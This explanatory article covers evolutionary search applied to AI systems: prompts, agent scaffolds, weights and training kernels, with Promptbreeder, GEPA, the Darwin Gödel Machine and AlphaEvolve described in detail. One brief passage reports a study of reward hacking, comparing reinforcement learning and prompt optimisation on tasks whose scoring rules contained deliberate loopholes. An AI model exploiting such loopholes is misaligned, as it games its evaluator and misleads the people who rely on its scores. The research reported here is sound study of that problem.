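# Evolutionary self-improvement of AI systems and their training infrastructure

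## What evolutionary search is and how it can be turned on AI itself

Evolutionary search improves something by making changed copies of it, scoring each copy and making the next copies from the ones it keeps. Engineers have long used it to design antennas, electronic circuits and robots. Language models have recently begun to write the changes. Because these models can write working code, researchers can now use the search to improve AI systems: the prompts a model receives, the code around it, the software and chips that train and run it, and the numbers it learns in training, called weights.

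Part of the interest in applying evolutionary search to AI comes from an older idea, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system gets better at producing its own next improvements. Evolutionary search may achieve this with much less foresight than a system would need to plan its own redesign, because it requires only a source of variations and a way to test them.

### The loop, with an example

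Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe a cycle of four stages that current systems share:

1. Selection. The system draws a parent from the archive, its stored collection of past candidates. The draw is random but usually favours high scores.
2. Mutation. A language model receives the parent's code, often with a few other good candidates as examples, and writes an edit. Applying the edit gives a changed copy.
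3. Evaluation. An automatic test, the evaluator, runs the copy and gives it a score.
4. Storage. The copy goes into the archive with its score, and the cycle starts again.

The search stops when time runs out or a candidate reaches a target score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on an evolutionary search system, describes the whole loop in six lines of pseudocode. It also notes the method's main restriction, which is that the loop must score every candidate automatically and so can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

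In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running programs) solves 20 of 50 test tasks. Each generation makes two modified copies. An archive keeps every copy that runs, and each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score.

| Generation | Candidate | Parent | Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | starting agent | 20 |
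| 1 | B | A | runs the project's tests before finishing | 24 |
| 1 | C | A | edits single lines instead of rewriting whole files | 18 |
| 2 | D | B | tries again when a test fails | 25 |
| 2 | E | C | displays the surrounding lines after each edit | 27 |
| 3 | F | D | keeps a longer record of earlier attempts | 23 |
| 3 | G | E | adds B's rule about running tests | 33 |

After the first generation the scores add up to 62, so B has a 39% chance in each draw, A 32% and C 29%. Suppose the loop draws B and C. After the second generation the scores add up to 114, and the loop draws D, which had a 22% chance, and E, which had 24%. The winner, G, descends from C, which scored lower than its parent. A loop that kept only its best candidate would have discarded C and never reached E or G.

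The search reached G without anyone having to predict it, but this took some luck, because two draws from the first archive pick C at least once only about half the time. Without foresight, a search needs more attempts.

### Language models as the source of mutations

In earlier work, the changes came from handwritten rules. Genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves programs, altered pieces of code at random, using functions and variables that researchers had to choose in advance. Random changes easily break code because one wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a small change to one weight in a neural network usually alters its behaviour only a little. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) notes that the number of possible edits also becomes very large if mutation works character by character.

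In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a language model trained on code changes from GitHub, each paired with the programmer's short description. Given a program and a description, the model writes a plausible edit. The description can be very loose. In their main experiment, the most common one, used for 40% of mutations, named only the function to change.

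"Evolution through Large Models" compared random mutation with mutation by a language model on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The experiment planted up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and measured how often a single mutation repaired them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and none of 100,000 tries repaired all five. The language model, which had only 300 million weights, could repair all five in one step. This toy problem favours the model because any programmer would recognise the answer, but it isolates an ability that random mutation lacks, that of making several changes that only work together.

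Whether such a search is still "blind" depends on what the word means. The psychologist Donald Campbell described human creativity as blind variation followed by selective retention, and psychologists argued for decades over "blind variation". *From Something Old to Something New* reports Dean Keith Simonton's answer that a variation is blind, though not necessarily random, if its chance of success played no part in producing it. *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* quotes a more exact condition, that the probabilities of the ideas must be "decoupled from their utilities".

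That condition makes blindness measurable, at least in principle. Suppose there are n possible changes, the search proposes change i with probability pᵢ, and the change would add uᵢ to the score. The expected gain from one proposal is then

Σ pᵢuᵢ = ū + n · Cov(p, u),

where ū is the average gain over all possible changes and the covariance measures how far the search favours the good ones. In a blind search the covariance is zero. If one edit out of ten is worth +5 and the other nine cost a point each, a blind search loses 0.4 points per proposal on average. A model that puts half its probability on the good edit, and spreads the rest over the bad ones, gains 2.

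Variation can be more or less blind. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* places human culture between total blindness and total sight, with variation and selection partly coupled. Language models belong somewhere on the same scale. Liang and colleagues call their edits deliberate, unlike the random edits of classical methods. Deliberate edits can still fail, so an evaluator is still needed.

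How far ahead a model can predict also matters. Foresight means predicting the result of a change before making it, and planning is foresight over several steps. A model can have some foresight without being able to plan. In the example, a sensible guess that agents should run tests is enough to produce B, while planning would have meant choosing C in order to reach G.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

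A search that keeps returning to its best candidate fills up with near copies of that candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how one early high-scoring candidate can dominate parent selection, leaving other promising regions unexplored. Two remedies are common, and many systems use both.

One method is to split the population into islands. Each island runs its own loop and draws parents only from its own candidates, but some of the best candidates occasionally migrate to a neighbouring island. *TIDE* (2026) cites research on rings and other layouts for connecting islands, which found a trade-off between spreading good traits quickly and preserving local variety. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an open-source system, restricts migration by letting a candidate leave its home island only once and always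 keeping each island's best candidate at home.

The other remedy, MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with a search for fast robots. The user picks features that vary between robots, such as height and weight, and divides each into bins to form a grid of cells. The algorithm then picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the robot in it and measures the child's speed, height and weight. The child takes the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A tall, slow robot therefore never competes with a short, fast one.

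This can help even a user who wants only the single fastest robot, because that robot may descend from poor designs, and the best short robot may descend from a tall one. Mouret and Clune reported that their method found better final solutions than other search methods, though they called their data preliminary. Lehman and colleagues later evolved Python programs that described simulated walking robots, and sorted the robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 cells. Each run started from one handwritten program and made about a million evaluations. For nearly all the starting programs, the runs filled most of the 1,728 cells.

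Programs need different features. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves document-search algorithms, gives every island its own grid, with code length on one axis and distance from the rest of the population on the other. AlphaEvolve's archive also draws on both islands and MAP-Elites, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the published description gives little more detail than that. In the invented example, a grid with "how the agent edits files" as a feature would have kept C as the best line-editing agent, whatever A scored.

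### What there is to change in an AI system

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ). The first term, theta, stands for the weights of the base model, the trained language model that powers the agent. The second, sigma, stands for the scaffold, everything around the model that makes it an agent. They break the scaffold down further:

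Σ = (p, m, T, g),

for prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The pair covers only what lasts. Working notes that the agent makes during one task and then discards do not belong to it.

Many searches leave the base model "frozen", with its weights fixed, and change only the scaffold, because scaffold changes are usually quick to make and easy to undo. Changing the weights generally takes training, costs far more and can affect everything the model does.

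The pair omits the software and hardware that train and run the model, so it helps to add them as a third term, H. Much of the computing happens in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A faster kernel reduces the computing time for every answer and every training run, and it can do so without changing the agent's answers.

| Part | What a mutation alters | What the evaluator can measure |
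|---|---|---|
| Prompts (Σ) | the wording of instructions | share of test questions answered correctly |
| Memory, tools, control logic (Σ) | the agent's own source code | tasks solved |
| Weights (θ) | the weights directly, or the recipe for training them | the resulting model's test score |
| Kernels and job schedulers (H) | the code that runs on chips or assigns work to machines | running time or wasted capacity |
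| Chip circuits (H) | the circuit design | circuit size, with a check that the function is the same |

These tests take very different amounts of time and compute. Timing a kernel is quick, scoring an agent means running it on many tasks, and scoring a training recipe means training a model. Scores guide the loop, so the slower and more compute-intensive they are to produce, the fewer generations it can run.

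### Improving a component, repeating it, and improving the improver

People use "self-improvement" to mean three different things. In the first, a search improves an AI component once, as when it finds a faster kernel and engineers install it. In the second, the search continues, and each round builds on the candidates that earlier rounds kept, so gains accumulate. The improver, which is the part of the system that proposes and applies changes, stays the same in both cases. If it is a frozen model with a fixed prompt, it is no more skilled in the hundredth round than in the first, and it will probably find less, since the easy gains tend to come early. In the third, the improver itself changes.

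Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires the improver to get better at improving. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, make the same distinction: repeated optimisation alone does not establish it. Write U for the improver and A for the thing it works on. Ordinary repetition is

Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ),

with the same U every time. In a self-referential loop the improver is among the things it can change:

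(Aₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Aₜ, Uₜ).

That only makes recursion possible, however. The loop is recursive in the strict sense if the later U produces better improvements than the earlier one. One could test this directly by giving both the same starting candidate and budget and comparing the improvements they find.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could already rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune bad rules, so it could not run the whole process without a person. Lehman and colleagues came closer to automating that process by further training their mutation model on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted in earlier runs. The search then did much better, but they did only one round of this training and left open whether more rounds would keep helping.

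Other cases are harder to classify. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model that powers it, which made that model cheaper to train but did not immediately make AlphaEvolve more skilful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, counts as recursive if an agent that is better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) state this as a key assumption in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

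### The Gödel machine, and why testing replaced proof

That system is named after a much stricter design. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which works from axioms describing the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the rewards and the resources that computation uses. The goal is to maximize a utility u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

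The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. It is looking for a theorem of one form:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

When it finds a proof, the machine switches, and the new code may replace the proof searcher as well.

The design is unusual because the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search, includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching now is better than waiting therefore ensures that the machine doesn't take a small gain and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The proof must also cover the later changes that the new code would make to itself, so improving the improver needs no separate argument. The machine makes no change until it has proved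 that the change is worthwhile, which puts it at the opposite extreme from blind search.

Some of the limits on this are logical. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they would help. Schmidhuber thought this mattered little, since humans could not prove it either. The practical limit is that nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model with billions of weights will behave on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that more tools ought to help a coding agent, yet a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that for most changes a proof of net benefit is impossible in practice.

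Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting from Schmidhuber's idea but replaced the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of coding tasks on which they run each altered agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) treats this as the step between Schmidhuber's idea and newer systems that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. A benchmark score is only evidence about a sample of tasks, and without the proof there is no guarantee against getting stuck on a small gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a varied archive of earlier agents to partly make up for the missing guarantee.

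Even benchmark scoring may be partly unnecessary. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, had a language model write several altered versions of an agent, read the code of all of them and merge the changes that seemed compatible, without scoring any version on tasks during the process. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, less than one task short of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7%. The method still used fixed checks to confirm that each version compiled and worked as a program, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed those checks.

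## Promptbreeder: evolving prompts and the instructions that rewrite them

The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and people mostly find good wordings by trial and error. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, uses evolutionary search instead. It also evolves some of the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts, which makes it an early self-referential loop built on a language model. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the search changes only p, the prompts, while the base model, Google's PaLM 2-L, stays frozen.

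### What evolves

Promptbreeder works with two kinds of text. A task-prompt is an instruction for answering questions, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". A mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt."

Each candidate, or "unit of evolution", usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model answers a question in two steps, using the first task-prompt to produce its working and the second to turn that working into a final answer. In a "few-shot" version, the unit also includes two or three worked examples that led to correct answers.

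To rewrite a task-prompt P, the system puts the mutation-prompt M in front of it and has the model continue the text:

P′ = LLM(M + P).

It can rewrite the mutation-prompt in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

Here H is the hyper-mutation-prompt, a single sentence by the researchers: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". H never changes.

A run starts from a short description of the problem. To make each starting task-prompt, the system joins the description to a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", which is general advice such as "Let's think step by step". The researchers supplied 39 thinking styles and more than 50 mutation-prompts.

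Promptbreeder selects units by tournament. It draws two units, keeps the one with the higher score and overwrites the other with a mutated copy of the winner. A unit's score is the share of correct answers on 100 random training questions. The main experiments used 50 units, so each generation had 25 tournaments, and most runs lasted 20 to 30 generations.

### The mutation operators

For each copy, the system picks a mutation operator at random. The operators fall into five classes.

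| Class | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | the problem description and the words "A list of 100 hints:", or the unit's own mutation-prompt and task-prompt | a new task-prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | a list of task-prompts from the population, or of the best ones in the unit's ancestry | the next entry in the list |
| Hypermutation | the problem description and a thinking style, or H and the unit's mutation-prompt | a new mutation-prompt, which the system immediately applies to the task-prompt |
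| Lamarckian mutation | workings that led to correct answers | an instruction that could have produced them |
| Crossover and context shuffling | nothing, because the system itself swaps in a task-prompt from another unit or replaces the worked examples, each with a 10% chance | nothing |

The Lamarckian class is named after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, and the trait passed on here is a successful piece of reasoning.

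These operators gave the model little information about why a prompt had scored well or badly. In early trials, the model failed to interpret the scores and copied entries from the list, so the researchers left the scores out. One operator lists the prompts from worst to best but falsely labels them as best first, because with a truthful label the model's new entry was too similar to the last prompt on the list.

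### One prompt through a generation

For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the problem description is the task-prompt quoted above, which asks for the answer as an Arabic numeral. One thinking style is "How can I break down this problem into smaller, more manageable parts?" A matching starting prompt in the paper is an instruction to solve the problem "by breaking the problem into smaller, more manageable parts".

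Suppose this prompt's unit answers 70 of its 100 questions correctly and its opponent answers 64. The unit wins, so the system copies it and happens to pick hypermutation. The system places H in front of the copy's mutation-prompt, "Make a variant of the prompt." The model might then write "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", a mutation-prompt that evolved in one of the runs. The system applies this new mutation-prompt to the task-prompt, then overwrites the loser with the copy, which now has a new task-prompt and mutation-prompt.

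The new unit must then win its own tournaments. Its score depends only on how well the model answers questions using its task-prompts, so nothing measures the mutation-prompt directly. A poor mutation-prompt can therefore survive for a long time if it is paired with a strong task-prompt, and a single unlucky rewrite can eliminate a good one.

### The 2023 results

Fernando and colleagues compared the evolved prompts with two main alternatives on the same base model. Plan-and-Solve+ is a handwritten prompt that has the model plan before it calculates. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) is an earlier program that infers prompts from examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

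| Dataset | Plan-and-Solve+ | APE | Promptbreeder | Promptbreeder, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 60.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 86.3 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 92.5 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| AddSub (maths) | 74.4 | 72.2 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| SingleEq (maths) | 94.7 | 82.2 | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 39.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 64.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.3 | 67.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
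| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 50.1 | 38.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

The comparison with APE favours Promptbreeder because Promptbreeder tuned its prompts separately for each dataset, while the APE column uses a single prompt that APE had found for MultiArith and GSM8K. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, two long evolved prompts reached 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line handwritten prompt.

Some of the winning prompts are odd. The best one for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and one for AddSub was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." This version of PaLM 2-L was not specially trained to follow instructions, which may be why a heading worked as well as a command. It is hard to see how anyone could have found these prompts without testing them, as the search did.

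### Did evolving the mutation-prompts help?

Evolving the mutation-prompts probably helped, but not by much. The closest rival on GSM8K, OPRO, scored 80.2% with a single fixed mutation-prompt. Promptbreeder scored 3.7 points higher, and that gap reflects everything it did differently, including its use of a larger set of operators.

Fernando and colleagues also counted how often each operator produced a copy that scored higher than its parent on GSM8K. Writing a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style succeeded most often, at 42%. But this operator ignores the unit's inherited mutation-prompt, so its success is evidence that fresh variety helps, not that gains build up over generations. Rewriting the inherited mutation-prompt with H succeeded 23% of the time, about twice the rate of direct mutation (12%). The counts don't measure the size of each gain, and some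 of the gains must be luck, because a score on 100 questions has a standard error of four points at 80% accuracy.

In one GSM8K run, evolution produced no better mutation-prompt than one the researchers had already written. The most successful one improved a task-prompt 24% of the time, and it is the same sentence as H apart from British spelling. The second, the one about separate sentences (18%), is the only one of the top three that looks new. The third (16%) is almost identical to one on the researchers' starting list.

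The ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, used a smaller setup of 10 units and 200 evaluations. Removing any of the self-referential operators nearly always hurt performance. The largest benefit came from rewriting the problem description in varied ways before evolution began. These results show how often the reduced system beat the full one, but not by how many points.

A further test on ETHOS replaced the problem description with the uninformative "Solve the Problem", and the full system still reached 81.6% accuracy. Removing hypermutation, the varied starting mutation-prompts and the varied starting task-prompts together reduced accuracy to 68.7%. Restoring hypermutation raised it to 70.4%, and restoring the varied mutation-prompts as well raised it to 73.7%. Hypermutation therefore accounted for 1.7 of the 12.9 lost points, although restoring the parts in a different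 order might have divided the points differently. Removing only the Lamarckian operator lowered accuracy more than removing all three, to 64.6%. Because the problem description said so little, the worked answers this operator uses were the system's main evidence about the task.

### What stays fixed

Promptbreeder can't change its weights, its evaluator, its tournament, its list of operators or the two-step way it answers questions. Fernando and colleagues point out that it finds new ways to make variants but not to judge them.

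Promptbreeder's most important limit is that the model's weights stay frozen. The same model answers the questions and rewrites both the task-prompts and the mutation-prompts. A better prompt can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't add an ability that no prompt could elicit.

A better mutation-prompt also has little time to improve the task-prompts. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) notes that Promptbreeder starts from scratch for each task, so it loses whatever it has learned about rewriting. *SePO* also notes that H, the instruction at the top of the process, is handwritten and fixed.

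### GEPA: rewriting a prompt after reading its mistakes

Most of Promptbreeder's operators rewrite a prompt without any record of the questions the model got wrong with it. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) supplies that record. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for AI systems that may contain several prompts, each for a different step.

In each round, GEPA runs a candidate on a small batch of training tasks and saves the trace, which consists of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any feedback from the evaluator, such as an error message. A language model then reads the prompt, traces and scores, works out which instructions caused the failures, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the new version scores higher, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

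The method for choosing parents resembles MAP-Elites, but keeps the best candidate for each validation task instead of the best of each kind. It drops candidates that another candidate makes redundant, then picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of validation tasks on which each is best. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always edited its top candidate.

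The resulting prompts are quite unlike "SOLUTION". In a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, GEPA expanded the one-line prompt for the second search into a page of advice. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

GEPA never changes its instruction for rewriting prompts, so it is less self-referential than Promptbreeder in this respect, but it needs far fewer trials. It used about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one scored attempt at one question. A Promptbreeder run of 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, each on 100 questions, uses 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reading the mistakes greatly reduces the amount of testing needed.

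### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a model by changing its weights. Agrawal and colleagues used a variant called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. They ran GRPO for 24,000 rollouts per task and compared it with GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
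|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking facts) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

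GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, using about a sixth as many rollouts on average. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. GRPO was clearly better on AIME, where a list of tips probably helps less than practice. It improved surprisingly little on the other tasks and lost a point on IFBench, so these results may understate what training can do.

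*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, a prompt optimizer, on three tasks whose scoring rules contained deliberate loopholes. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls, but GEPA tended to end with lower scores, and on two of the tasks no prompt fully matched the trained model. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA explores less well because it makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones. A single prompt can also hold only a limited amount of information.

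*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which GEPA's first author co-wrote, likewise concludes that prompt search alone usually can't match training. The paper combines the two, alternating a round of GEPA with several steps of reinforcement learning. On two tasks, the combination needed a third as many training steps to reach the best score of reinforcement learning alone, and on another it needed about 70% as many. Curves fitted to the results also levelled off higher for the combination than for reinforcement learning alone: 47.4% against 43.0% for predicting the output of code, 49.2% against 46.4% for maths, and 25.0% against 17.3% for a hard version of HoVer.

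The combination also changed the weights less, which left the model better able to learn something new. A model trained on maths with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% when given the hard HoVer task and stayed there. The model trained with the combined method learned the task almost as well as one with no maths training.

Prompt search is therefore the more efficient way to get early gains, but changing the weights usually improves a system further. Prompt search is also still becoming more efficient. *ROMA* (2026) describes a variant of GEPA, called GEPA+, that needed 150 scoring calls where GEPA needed 560, and it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 91.7% on a privacy benchmark.

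### Improving the rewriter since 2023

Recent systems improve the mutation step in several ways, including by giving it more information. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) introduces CoCoEvolve, which uses a coding agent to write the changes. Before editing, the agent can search the records of all earlier candidates and run experiments in the environment. In one case, it discovered from an older candidate's trace that all matching fees are added together, which the parent's own failures did not show.

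Another approach is to train the model that writes the prompts, so the search changes that model's weights but no others. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports 95.3% with this method on a task about listing letters, against 77.0% for GEPA, which had been competitive early on.

Other systems have since used Promptbreeder's idea of evolving the rewriting instruction. AlphaEvolve evolves some of the text in its own prompts, and later systems write the whole improver as a program. *One Prompt Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system that extracts information to suit different users. The system collects its successful edits, and a language model uses them to rewrite the instruction that guides future edits. The evaluation tests the improver directly by measuring how quickly the new instruction adapts prompts to previously unseen users.

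SePO does this too, and it removes Promptbreeder's fixed H. Its improver is a "prompt agent", a language model with a prompt for rewriting other prompts. In the first stage, the agent rewrites its own prompt. Each new version is scored by how much its rewrites raise accuracy on a mixture of tasks, so a version can't survive just because it is paired with a good task-prompt. In the second stage, the best version stays fixed and improves the prompt for one target task. Both stages run for five generations with two children each.

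Tao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prompt agent and DeepSeek-V3.2 to answer the questions. Across five benchmarks, a handwritten prompt averaged 71.9%. The search raised this to 74.9% with a handwritten rewriter and to 76.4% with the evolved one. Evolving the rewriter added 1.4 points, close to the 1.7 points from hypermutation on ETHOS. Replacing the archive with a search that always edits the latest candidate had a larger effect, lowering the score by 3.7 points.

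The evolved rewriter added 3.6 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but nothing on Sudoku. Sudoku accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.9% with the evolved rewriter, but the handwritten one reached 99.95%, so the gain came from the ordinary search. Tao and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that the rewriting skill carries over to new kinds of task, because the first stage had included no Sudoku. The cost is better evidence of transfer, since one $37 run of the first stage produced a rewriter that served all five benchmarks, whereas Promptbreeder would have had to evolve its mutation-prompts five times.

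## AlphaEvolve: evolving the code that trains and runs Gemini

Promptbreeder and its successors change the text a model is given, while AlphaEvolve changes code. Google has used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips that train and run its models. In one case, Google's Gemini language models wrote changes that made Gemini itself faster to train. Novikov and colleagues describe this case and three others in their 2025 white paper, along with the search that produced the changes.

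### What the user supplies

A user gives AlphaEvolve a program and a way to score it. The user puts special comments around each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects the evolving blocks to the scoring function. The starting code has to run, but it can be as crude as a one-line function that always returns the same number.

The scoring function runs the program and returns one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. Scoring may take seconds on a mathematical problem, but it takes far longer when the function trains and tests a whole machine-learning model.

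Writing these inputs can be quick, but getting the goal right can take much longer. In the 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues reported that most of their experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring rules led to valid solutions.

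### One step of the search

Each step begins with the prompt sampler, which writes the prompt for the language model. It draws a parent program and several others from the archive and includes them in the prompt with their scores. The user can add background material, such as equations or research papers, and can supply several wordings for parts of the prompt. The sampler picks among these wordings at random so that the model's answers vary more.

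In the white paper's example, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version that classified 79.6% of images correctly and the parent, which reached 86.2%. The model's response describes the network as too small and proposes increasing its number of building blocks from three to six and replacing the training algorithm with a variant that discourages large weights.

The model writes each change as a search-and-replace block containing an exact piece of the parent's code and its replacement. One reply can contain several blocks, so a single mutation can change distant parts of a program. If the evolving code is very short or needs a complete rewrite, the user can have the model write out all of it instead.

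AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

The evaluator then tests the new program in stages of increasing difficulty, starting with a small test that removes broken programs. A candidate moves on only if it has done well enough so far. Suppose a full test takes ten hours, a quick one takes six minutes, and 90% of candidates fail the quick one. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 1,100 hours of computing instead of 10,000.

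AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate. It divides that work among many machines where possible to get scores sooner. For qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, a language model can provide an extra score.

Scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so showing them to the model leads to more varied ideas.

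The results go into the program database, AlphaEvolve's name for its archive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, describes a filter that admits only high-ranking programs that work correctly. AlphaEvolve writes new programs while it tests others, instead of waiting for a whole generation to finish. This maximizes the number of ideas it can try on a fixed budget.

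AlphaEvolve also evolves part of its own prompt. In an extra step, the language model suggests instructions and background for the prompts that request changes. AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs, much as Promptbreeder evolves its mutation-prompts alongside its task-prompts. The rest of the improver, including the sampler, the database rules and the models' weights, stays fixed during a run.

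### The predecessor, FunSearch

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to find new mathematical constructions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to test one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines or AI chips |
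| Model outputs per search | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | none | better results |
| Information in the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, test results and background |
| Scores | one | several |

Infrastructure became a practical target mainly because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs rather than millions. If each candidate takes 100 hours of computing to test, a million candidates would take 100 million hours, while 5,000 would take 500,000. AlphaEvolve also gets better results from larger models, so it improves whenever Google gives it a better Gemini model.

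### The Gemini kernel and its tile sizes

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses. The faster training of Gemini came instead from a better rule for tiling, which means cutting large matrices into pieces.

An AI chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The matrices in a language model are too big for the fast memory, so the kernel loads a small block, or tile, from each matrix, multiplies the two and adds the product to a tile of the result. It repeats this until the whole result is computed.

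Bigger tiles mean fewer trips to the slow memory. In a simple version of the method, multiplying two n × n matrices with t × t tiles requires the chip to read

2n³ / t

numbers from slow memory. For n = 4,096, tiles of 128 × 128 need about 1.07 billion reads, and tiles of 256 × 256 need half as many. But the larger tiles take up four times as much fast memory. They can also fit the matrix badly. A matrix with 300 rows needs two tiles of 256, which cover 512 rows, so 41% of the rows that the chip processes are padding. Three tiles of 128 cover 384 rows, and only 22% of those are padding.

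The best choice therefore depends on the shape of the matrices. Novikov and colleagues also list as factors the shapes that the chip's multiplication unit handles best, the chip's memory capacity, the memory that neighbouring operations need, any extra operations built into the kernel, and details of the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip.

Engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. They could run an automatic search, but had to repeat it whenever the shapes changed, which interrupted research. Or they could write a general rule, which worked for any shape but took a lot of expert effort. AlphaEvolve's task was to write a better general rule.

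The team collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They used half to guide the search and held out the other half to test whether the rule also worked on new shapes. For each candidate rule, the evaluator timed the kernel on actual TPUs (Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips).

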